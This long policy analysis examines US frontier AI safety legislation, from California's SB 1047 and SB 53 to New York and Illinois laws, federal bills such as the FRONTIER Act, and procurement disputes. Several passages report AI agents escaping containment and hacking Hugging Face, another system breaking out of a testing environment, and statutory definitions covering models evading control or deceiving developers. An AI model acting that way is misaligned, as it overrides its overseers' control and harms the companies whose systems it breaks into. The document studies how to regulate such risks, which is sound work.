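California's first attempt, SB 1047, was far more ambitious. The 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the whole system down, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached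 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after an unusual intervention by eight of California's members of Congress. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it held even the most basic uses of those large models to strict standards. But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided it rested on evidence.

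Newsom also cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as a sign that experts were already informing policy. When Trump took office less than four months later, this became a much weaker reason for California to hold back.

To get the evidence he wanted, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published on 17 June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It argued that companies know the most about their own models, so the state should rely on their expertise but also protect employees who report dangers, let outsiders check the companies' claims, and make companies disclose what they find. Its example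 of what happens without such rules was the tobacco industry, which suppressed research on its products.

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill but reported that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to one of its models because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

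Wiener expanded SB 53 three weeks later to follow the report's recommendations. He then gave up a good deal over the summer to reduce opposition. Compared with earlier versions, the final bill:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million;
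- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers, leaving the Department of Technology to advise legislators instead;
- removed contractors, such as outside red-teamers, from the whistleblower protections;
- limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, rather than disclose those risks publicly.

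*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) blames industry lobbying for weakening the bill. This is plausible, since business groups were still asking for changes in September. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late changes to the whistleblower section. The section covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Everyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts. This leaves a real gap, because a company could do something very dangerous with a new model without breaking any law.

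Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. The law departs from his experts' advice in at least two ways. They favored independent evaluation, but Wiener had to drop that requirement. They also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, since a small developer can build a dangerous model. Business groups quoted this warning to legislators, but the revenue threshold stayed in the law.

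For advocates, the largest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was the power to stop a release. SB 53 is more like the reporting duty in Biden's order than like SB 1047. It improves on that duty because much of the information is public and no single official can cancel the requirement. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called the signing the end of a multi-year campaign that the group had run with Wiener, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

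The biggest companies already published much of what SB 53 requires. Anthropic argued that the law was still useful because developers might otherwise cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete. This is probably the best argument for a law that mostly makes existing practice mandatory.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, in a form tougher than California's SB 53. The bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and amendments then brought it much closer to SB 53. They kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million.

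Illinois became the third state to pass an AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. He complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar. The act copied the common template but added yearly independent audits, which Wiener had given up less than ten months earlier. No state had required such audits before (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

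The three laws cover nearly the same companies. A "frontier developer" is a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from the 2023 order. Most of the duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, limit them and protect their model weights. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it.

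AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

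The table shows the main differences. It draws partly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the three laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
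| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Power to write detailed rules | Very little; the emergency office may accept equivalent federal incident rules | Some, held by the Department of Financial Services | None stated |
| Filings with the state on a developer's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits and some other duties from January 2028 |

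California also requires a company to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The penalties are small for these companies. A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and the largest developers earn many times more. Bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent, but it only works if violations become public.

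### The first year of SB 53

California's incident rules have already failed to cover an event of the kind safety advocates had warned about. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener says Newsom should have chosen the original draft.

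The definitions help explain the result. An incident counts only if someone is hurt after a model escapes control or an outsider gets access to its weights, if a catastrophic risk materializes, or if the model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So a model can break into another company's systems without triggering a report, as long as nobody is injured and the damage stays under a billion dollars. The law mostly leaves out near misses, which it should cover because it is meant to gather early evidence of danger.

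New York and Illinois largely copied these definitions, so their laws probably have the same gap, and a 72-hour deadline does not help when an incident does not have to be reported.

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public so far. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers can be fined. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so. Outsiders can't easily check who is complying, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized summaries of the reports from January 2027. The other two laws are not yet in force.

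California is still settling basic questions, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls the law a critical first step but recommends stronger independent evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Cuéllar and others behind it had also worked on the 2025 report, so it is not an outside review, but their involvement makes the criticism more persuasive.

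### Whether states have the capacity

Bullock, who works on AI law and considers himself part of the safety camp, thinks the three state laws were groundbreaking. But he thinks states lack the staff, expertise and legal authority to regulate AI companies well.

Under the Illinois act, companies will choose and pay their own safety auditors, who will therefore compete to be the least demanding. The act requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but it gives no agency explicit power to define these requirements. Bullock fears that the audits will become rubber stamps, with only the uncertain threat of lawsuits to discourage this.

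American public companies also pay their own auditors, but a federally created board inspects those auditors and can punish them. The federal bill that Bullock prefers would still have developers hire their own auditors, but a federal agency would license them and could revoke their licenses. Illinois's lack of such a supervisor is a bigger problem than the payment itself.

His other example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match the detail its competitors provide. SB 53 even gives large developers a reason to be vague, because it fines them for breaking commitments in their own frameworks.

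But the xAI case reflects the bargain in Sacramento more than the limits of the state's abilities. Legislators chose not to set any standard for what a framework must contain. They could have set a minimum or given an agency the power to set one, as New York did to some extent. It is less clear whether a state agency could enforce detailed standards against a company like xAI, and Bullock doubts that New York's financial regulator can match the Commerce Department.

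Some broader evidence supports his worry. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied the reports of 18 state committees on AI and found that the reports tended to discuss risk only cursorily. They also note that state policymakers often lack technical expertise. California is better placed than most states, since it could recruit many of its experts from its own universities.

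The usual reply is that legislators meant these laws as a foundation, and Bullock accepts this. California has started to build on it. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for assessing AI systems and requires assessors to be experts who are independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Taking part is voluntary, so the framework only partly replaces the audits that Wiener dropped. The state's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill for stronger guardrails and "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

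Members of Congress from both parties have also borrowed from SB 53, which advocates helped to pass in California. Their draft Great American AI Act, released in 2026, takes some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from the state law. The drafters copied these provisions after only a few months in force, so their choice doesn't prove that the provisions work.

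## Writing federal oversight into statute

The Commerce Department created CAISI on its own authority, so Lutnick could rename it and rewrite its task list in June 2025 without asking Congress. If a statute established the center, a later secretary could not abolish it without a vote of Congress. Congress could also give the center powers over AI companies that no department can give itself, and it decides how much any agency may spend.

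Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in a Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that policy for such a transformative technology "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", and that it must survive changes of administration as well as of Congress. This is too strong as a general rule, since the Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without any Republican votes and survived years of repeal attempts. But an AI bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so its sponsors would almost certainly need both parties anyway.

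### The bills to codify CAISI

The main Senate bill is the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, calls it a longstanding bipartisan measure. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, sponsors the 2026 version. It would write the center into law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors.

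On 19 December 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed and three colleagues proposed a stronger body, an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department led by an under secretary whom the White House would nominate, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The bill had no real chance of passing because that Congress had only about two weeks left.

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 to advance H.R. 9363, a bill by Obernolte. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text drafted for the meeting, would keep the center inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials.

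The bill would mostly give a legal basis to what CAISI already does. CAISI's mission would be to measure the risks of AI systems, help agencies and outside organizations share information about them, and support American leadership in the field. Developers could volunteer their models for tests on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Like Lutnick's task list, the bill does not mention loss of control, though the director could probably test for it under a general power to evaluate any relevant AI system.

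The center would have no power to make or enforce rules. Information a company gave the center would stay secret unless the company agreed to publication, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. These protections would give developers a reason to cooperate, but a very alarming test result could not by itself become grounds for regulation.

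The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That access would be valuable for a small office several layers down in the Commerce Department. But the Commerce Secretary would still choose the director without Senate confirmation, so a secretary who thought the work was pointless could appoint a director who thought the same.

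The budget caused the most discussion in committee. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 technical experts hired on special terms, which allow pay up to the vice president's salary.

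An authorization only permits spending, and Congress still has to appropriate the money. Congress can also fund CAISI without codifying it, and had already appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, although no statute established it. An authorized amount mainly gives the center's supporters a figure to cite in each year's budget debate.

Committee approval appears to be as far as H.R. 9363 has got.

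### The Great American AI Act draft

Three weeks before the committee vote, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the much more ambitious Great American AI Act. Sponsors publish such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. The 269-page text incorporated Young's bill and about a dozen others, many of them on education, jobs or research.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have moved CAISI out of NIST, which does not regulate, and turned it into something close to a regulator. It would have authorized $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times what Congress allowed for 2026. CAISI could also have charged fees to large developers and to the auditors it licensed.

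The duties on developers were much like those in California's SB 53, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the reports would have gone to CAISI. The Commerce Department could also have set minimum standards for safety frameworks and model reports, which would have helped with vague frameworks like xAI's. A violation would have cost up to $1 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A violation lasting a full year could therefore have cost up to $365 million, enough to matter even to a large company.

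The draft also defined a reportable incident more broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the definition did not require actual harm. Loss of control of a model was enough, so a developer would probably have had to report an event like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold.

An independent verification organization licensed by CAISI would have audited each large developer every six months. It would have checked that the company was obeying the law and judged whether its precautions were adequate. The draft's standard for adequacy was "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

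This standard could be very permissive. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, and a leading developer could plausibly claim much more than that in benefits. The people who benefit may also be different from the people who bear the risk. A lot would depend on how CAISI and the auditors counted deaths and estimated probabilities that nobody can measure well.

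Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would displace so many state laws. He also criticized the whistleblower section for protecting only people who reported violations of federal AI law, most of whom state law already covers. Like California's general whistleblower law, it left out employees who warned officials about a serious but legal danger. He preferred the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa) that covers such warnings.

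Bullock also criticized the draft for leaving unclear what would happen when an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. CAISI could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or refusing to show it the records, but a developer that hired an auditor and shared its records might have been free to ignore the auditor's advice. Bullock thought CAISI might fix this through rulemaking but worried that courts would reject the attempt, since they have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix both problems.

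The draft also had an expiry date, although its sponsors wanted the policy to be "built to last". The section on CAISI and the transparency and audit requirements would have ended three years after enactment. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, they would have lapsed at the end of 2029, during the next president's first year. H.R. 9363 has a similar clause with a five-year limit.

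An expiry date removes much of the protection that codifying is supposed to provide. Under these clauses, supporters would have to find the votes to renew the statute, instead of opponents having to find the votes to repeal it, and the Senate's 60-vote hurdle would help the opponents. The Commerce Department could keep the center open under its own authority, as it does now, but the center would lose any powers that only Congress can grant.

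### Building capacity before a crisis

Some people thought a federal law would add little because California, New York and Illinois already had similar requirements. Bullock replied that it would help the federal government build expertise. Bullock argued that AI may have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the government may have to regulate it heavily. That work will fall to federal agencies, because states have far less money and expertise and cannot realistically run high-stakes national security projects. Agencies cannot learn to do such work in days or even months, so Bullock concluded that the government should start now.

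As with insurance, people can accept the argument without believing a crisis is likely, as long as they believe that one is possible and that being unprepared would do serious damage.

Bullock also cited the Trump administration's use of export controls on 12 June 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model. He took no firm position on whether the decision was right, but objected that officials had apparently been caught by surprise and had relied on powers never designed for AI, without due process for the company. An agency that already tested models and knew the developers might have handled it better.

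The weak point is expertise, which can disappear quickly. Most of the AI specialists the Biden administration hired were gone within months of its end, and a statute does not keep people in their jobs. Bullock recognized that Lutnick had shown little interest in AI safety and might run the new system badly. He answered that the legal powers would still be there when officials became more willing to use them. That is a good argument for writing the powers into law early, but a weaker one about expertise, which depends on steady budgets and competitive pay.

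Licensed auditors might help oversight last because they work for private organizations, so a new administration could not dismiss them along with federal staff. In *What They’re Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said outside evaluation was a good way to build capacity fast. But without a law requiring developers to hire them, auditors would lose most of their business.

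### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's oversight provisions on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. It has narrower effects on state law and sorts developers into tiers, with each tier adding to the duties of the one below. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes them:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
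|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it; register; hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed verification organization continually assess whether precautions are adequate |

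Counting spending improves on California's revenue test because it covers companies that invest heavily before they sell much. But a developer must meet both conditions to enter a tier, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a secret model and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier.

The biggest addition is a power to stop an AI model, which advocates had sought since SB 1047 and the Center for AI Policy's model bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

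The act would also limit the government, because federal officials could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the process it sets out. This limit is partly a response to the Fable episode, though officials could still try to justify an export ban on other grounds.

A verification organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This gives auditors' findings more force than they had in the June draft, but only in an emergency. For less urgent problems, the act relies largely on future regulations, which must specify when corrective action is mandatory.

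Those regulations would come from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give this official 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, set up the licensing system and define which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. The under secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, which is a mistake if better training methods keep making smaller runs more dangerous.

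The FRONTIER Act devotes one line, in its definitions, to the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the act authorizes no money for the office, grants it no special hiring power and allows only limited fees. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The act never mentions CAISI, which had recently lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The post's author had low expectations of CAISI but doubted that a new office would do better.

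The FRONTIER Act may leave CAISI out simply because it reworks the parts of the June draft that concern the Commerce Department's oversight of developers, and H.R. 9363 was already on its way to codifying the center. H.R. 9363 would preserve a team that can test models but give it no authority. The FRONTIER Act would create a powerful official but provide almost no staff to do the work. The two bills would fit together reasonably well if Congress passed both and connected them.

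The whistleblower section disappeared altogether. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, calls this odd because the act lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially. An employee could use that channel, but the act would not stop the company from firing them for it.

Despite these gaps, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was more restrained, calling it a step in the right direction. Both remarks come from Trahan's collection of endorsements, which leaves out opponents, but Bullock had been willing to reject the June draft. He also warned that passing such a bill would be hard.

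Events made the case seem more urgent. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the act, noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had supported the June draft, asked for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the time (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

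### What advocates asked for, and the November proposals

Safety groups set out their own minimum demands in a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signatories included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, and they wanted any federal law to be a floor that states could exceed.

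The FRONTIER Act meets the second demand and part of the first. The under secretary would decide what a safety framework must cover, but each developer would still choose the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous. A company could therefore set a lenient threshold, stick to it and pass its compliance audit. Only the very large developers would have an outside body judging whether their whole approach was adequate. The act would stop states from going further on audits, transparency or incident reporting.

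On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed revisions that include an Office of AI Security and corrective orders. An office with staff and money would address the complaint about the one-line under secretary. Corrective orders could close the gap that Bullock found in June if officials could use them to make a developer fix a weakness before it became an emergency.

The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties and give the government emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling",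 which was the advocates' third demand. Maloy stressed that it would bring in outsiders to check companies' work and leave room for Utah's own safeguards.

The two bills have similar oversight provisions, which suggests that some members of both parties now agree on the basic design. They differ mainly on state laws, an issue that already mattered to advocates. In June, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Great American AI Act for its bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control but opposed its preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

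Targeted News Service reported that Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released a full discussion draft on 2 December. That left a month before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

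## Putting safety conditions into government purchasing

An agency that buys an AI model can already set terms for it, as it does for trucks or software, so advocates who want safety conditions in government contracts don't have to wait for Congress to pass a bill like the FRONTIER Act. A supplier that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract.

Tests that the government requires when it buys a model could also make that model safer for everyone, because companies usually prefer to build one product for all their customers. And a contract stays in force after the officials who negotiated it have left.

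Both points are weaker for AI than they sound. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, describes how the company built separate "Claude Gov" models for national security customers and gave the department its own usage policy. A condition on those models might never affect the public version. Contracts can also be short. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the department was for two years, and federal agencies can normally end a contract early if it no longer suits them.

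### How a condition gets into a contract

OMB issues memos that tell agencies what to require. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many agencies buy from and writes clauses for them. The Defense Department has its own purchasing rules. Congress can override all of these by statute, often in the annual defense act.

Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" is a good example of how a presidential order becomes a contract term. He signed it on 23 July 2025. On 11 December, OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. On 8 May, more than nine months after Trump signed the order, a Department of Energy letter with the same title (Department of Energy, 2026) told contracting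 officers, who sign contracts for the government, to insert a standard clause when they buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

If a supplier breaks the clause, the department can give it written notice and a deadline to fix the problem at its own expense. If the supplier misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, stop using parts of the system, record the failure in the supplier's performance evaluation or end the contract. For a supplier with a large contract, these measures could cost far more than the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53.

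But agencies often buy AI through a reseller or as part of another company's software, so the developer may not be a party to the contract. Vought acknowledged that what an agency can find out then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

### The "woke AI" rules

Under the order's two principles, models the government buys must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty. Neither principle is about severe harm from AI.

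Some of the paperwork is still useful for safety. Vought told agencies to request an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a model card or similar document. Model cards often list the risks a developer has identified and what it has done about them. Agencies may also ask whether a developer modified a model to comply with any non-federal government's rules, which could reveal the influence of state laws.

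The Energy Department went further, requiring its officials to assess a system's likely impact before buying it and its chief AI officer to approve high-impact purchases in writing. The department can't use a system until it has been tested for security flaws and robustness. Suppliers must give advance notice of major changes that are likely to affect safety, and describe their red-team testing if asked. Safety advocates might have proposed many of these terms themselves, and a later administration could keep them while dropping the ones about ideology.

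But the rules leave out some of the most dangerous settings. They exempt national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow them there. The Energy Department's letter also excludes its management and operating contracts, under which contractors run national laboratories and nuclear weapons sites. Lawfare criticized OMB's memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The Energy Department's clause also relies on self-evaluation, since the supplier runs the bias tests and provides a summary on request.

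OMB's memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the director extends it, but the clause would remain in contracts that already include it. The Energy Department's letter has no expiry date.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, the seller wanted the safety conditions. Anthropic let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

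In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in a new deployment. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

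Hegseth thought a company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for him, said Anthropic had suggested the department call the company in real time to request an exception. Objecting to that is reasonable, since an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to phone a supplier. But the department could have solved the problem by buying from another company, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help it switch.

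Hegseth told Anthropic that if it did not accept the department's terms by 27 February, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. (Biden had used the same act to make AI developers report their safety tests.) Anthropic refused. On the 27th, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

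Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had misused a 2010 law that Congress wrote to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. By then, the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already in military use.

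The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the second designation, reasoning that the financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war. Trade associations, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court upheld the designation on 25 September, holding that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

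The vote was 2–1, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to, since it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

Neither court told the department to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its suppliers and could lawfully end its contracts with the company. Anthropic's lawyer had made a similar point in May, arguing that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

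Whether a supplier's safety limit holds depends heavily on what its competitors will accept. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If those vendors' products are nearly as good, the main effect of insisting on a limit is to lose the sale.

The dispute also suggests that contracts alone give the government modest leverage over a big developer. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Much of the pressure came from Hegseth's ban on dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which Lin found he had no authority to impose. Advocates who hope to use purchasing to change how a developer runs its whole business may also face legal limits.

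### The GSA clause

GSA proposed a similar term for civilian contracts in early 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. On 2 April, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the license in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026).

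GSA pulled back from the license in June. Its new draft also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained. Advocates therefore got a change they had asked for, but it only gave suppliers more freedom to set their own safety limits and did not require them to set any.

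It is also hard to say how much credit the advocates deserve. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the final text included changes some industry groups had requested. But Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting in August, including to the "unbiased AI principles".

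The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a "deviation", which let the agency start using it before formal rulemaking. That was faster, but a later administration could withdraw a deviation more easily than a finished regulation.

### The annual defense acts

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, which gives advocates a regular chance to put purchasing conditions into law. The act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, required the Defense Department to develop security standards for the AI it buys, against dangers such as tampering and theft, and to apply them to suppliers. It also required the department to set up a steering committee on much more advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). Better security would make a dangerous model harder to steal, but a supplier could meet these standards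 with a model that is unsafe in other ways.

Lawmakers had not finished the 2027 act by early December 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the House and Senate versions that July and interpreted both as attempts to check the department's power over policy. Their provisions include bans on certain sources of supply and frameworks for managing supply chain risk. The Senate version also restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The restriction matters because purchasing conditions only work if officials put them into contracts, and Congress has few quick ways to make them do so.

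### State purchasing

States also buy AI, and they may keep control over those purchases even if Congress overrides many of their other AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws proposes exempting state purchasing from preemption. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) found the same exemption in the federal preemption proposals it reviewed.

State purchasing is a fairly safe route legally, but probably not a powerful one. A single state is a small customer for a frontier developer, which would lose little by refusing its terms. A group of large states using the same clause would have more influence.

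Enforcement is another difficulty. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and read 49 governance documents from 19 states. They found that North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but gives those people no right they can enforce. Purchasing conditions usually have the same weakness, because residents generally can't sue if a supplier breaks its contract and the state does nothing.

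### Which conditions survived a change of policy

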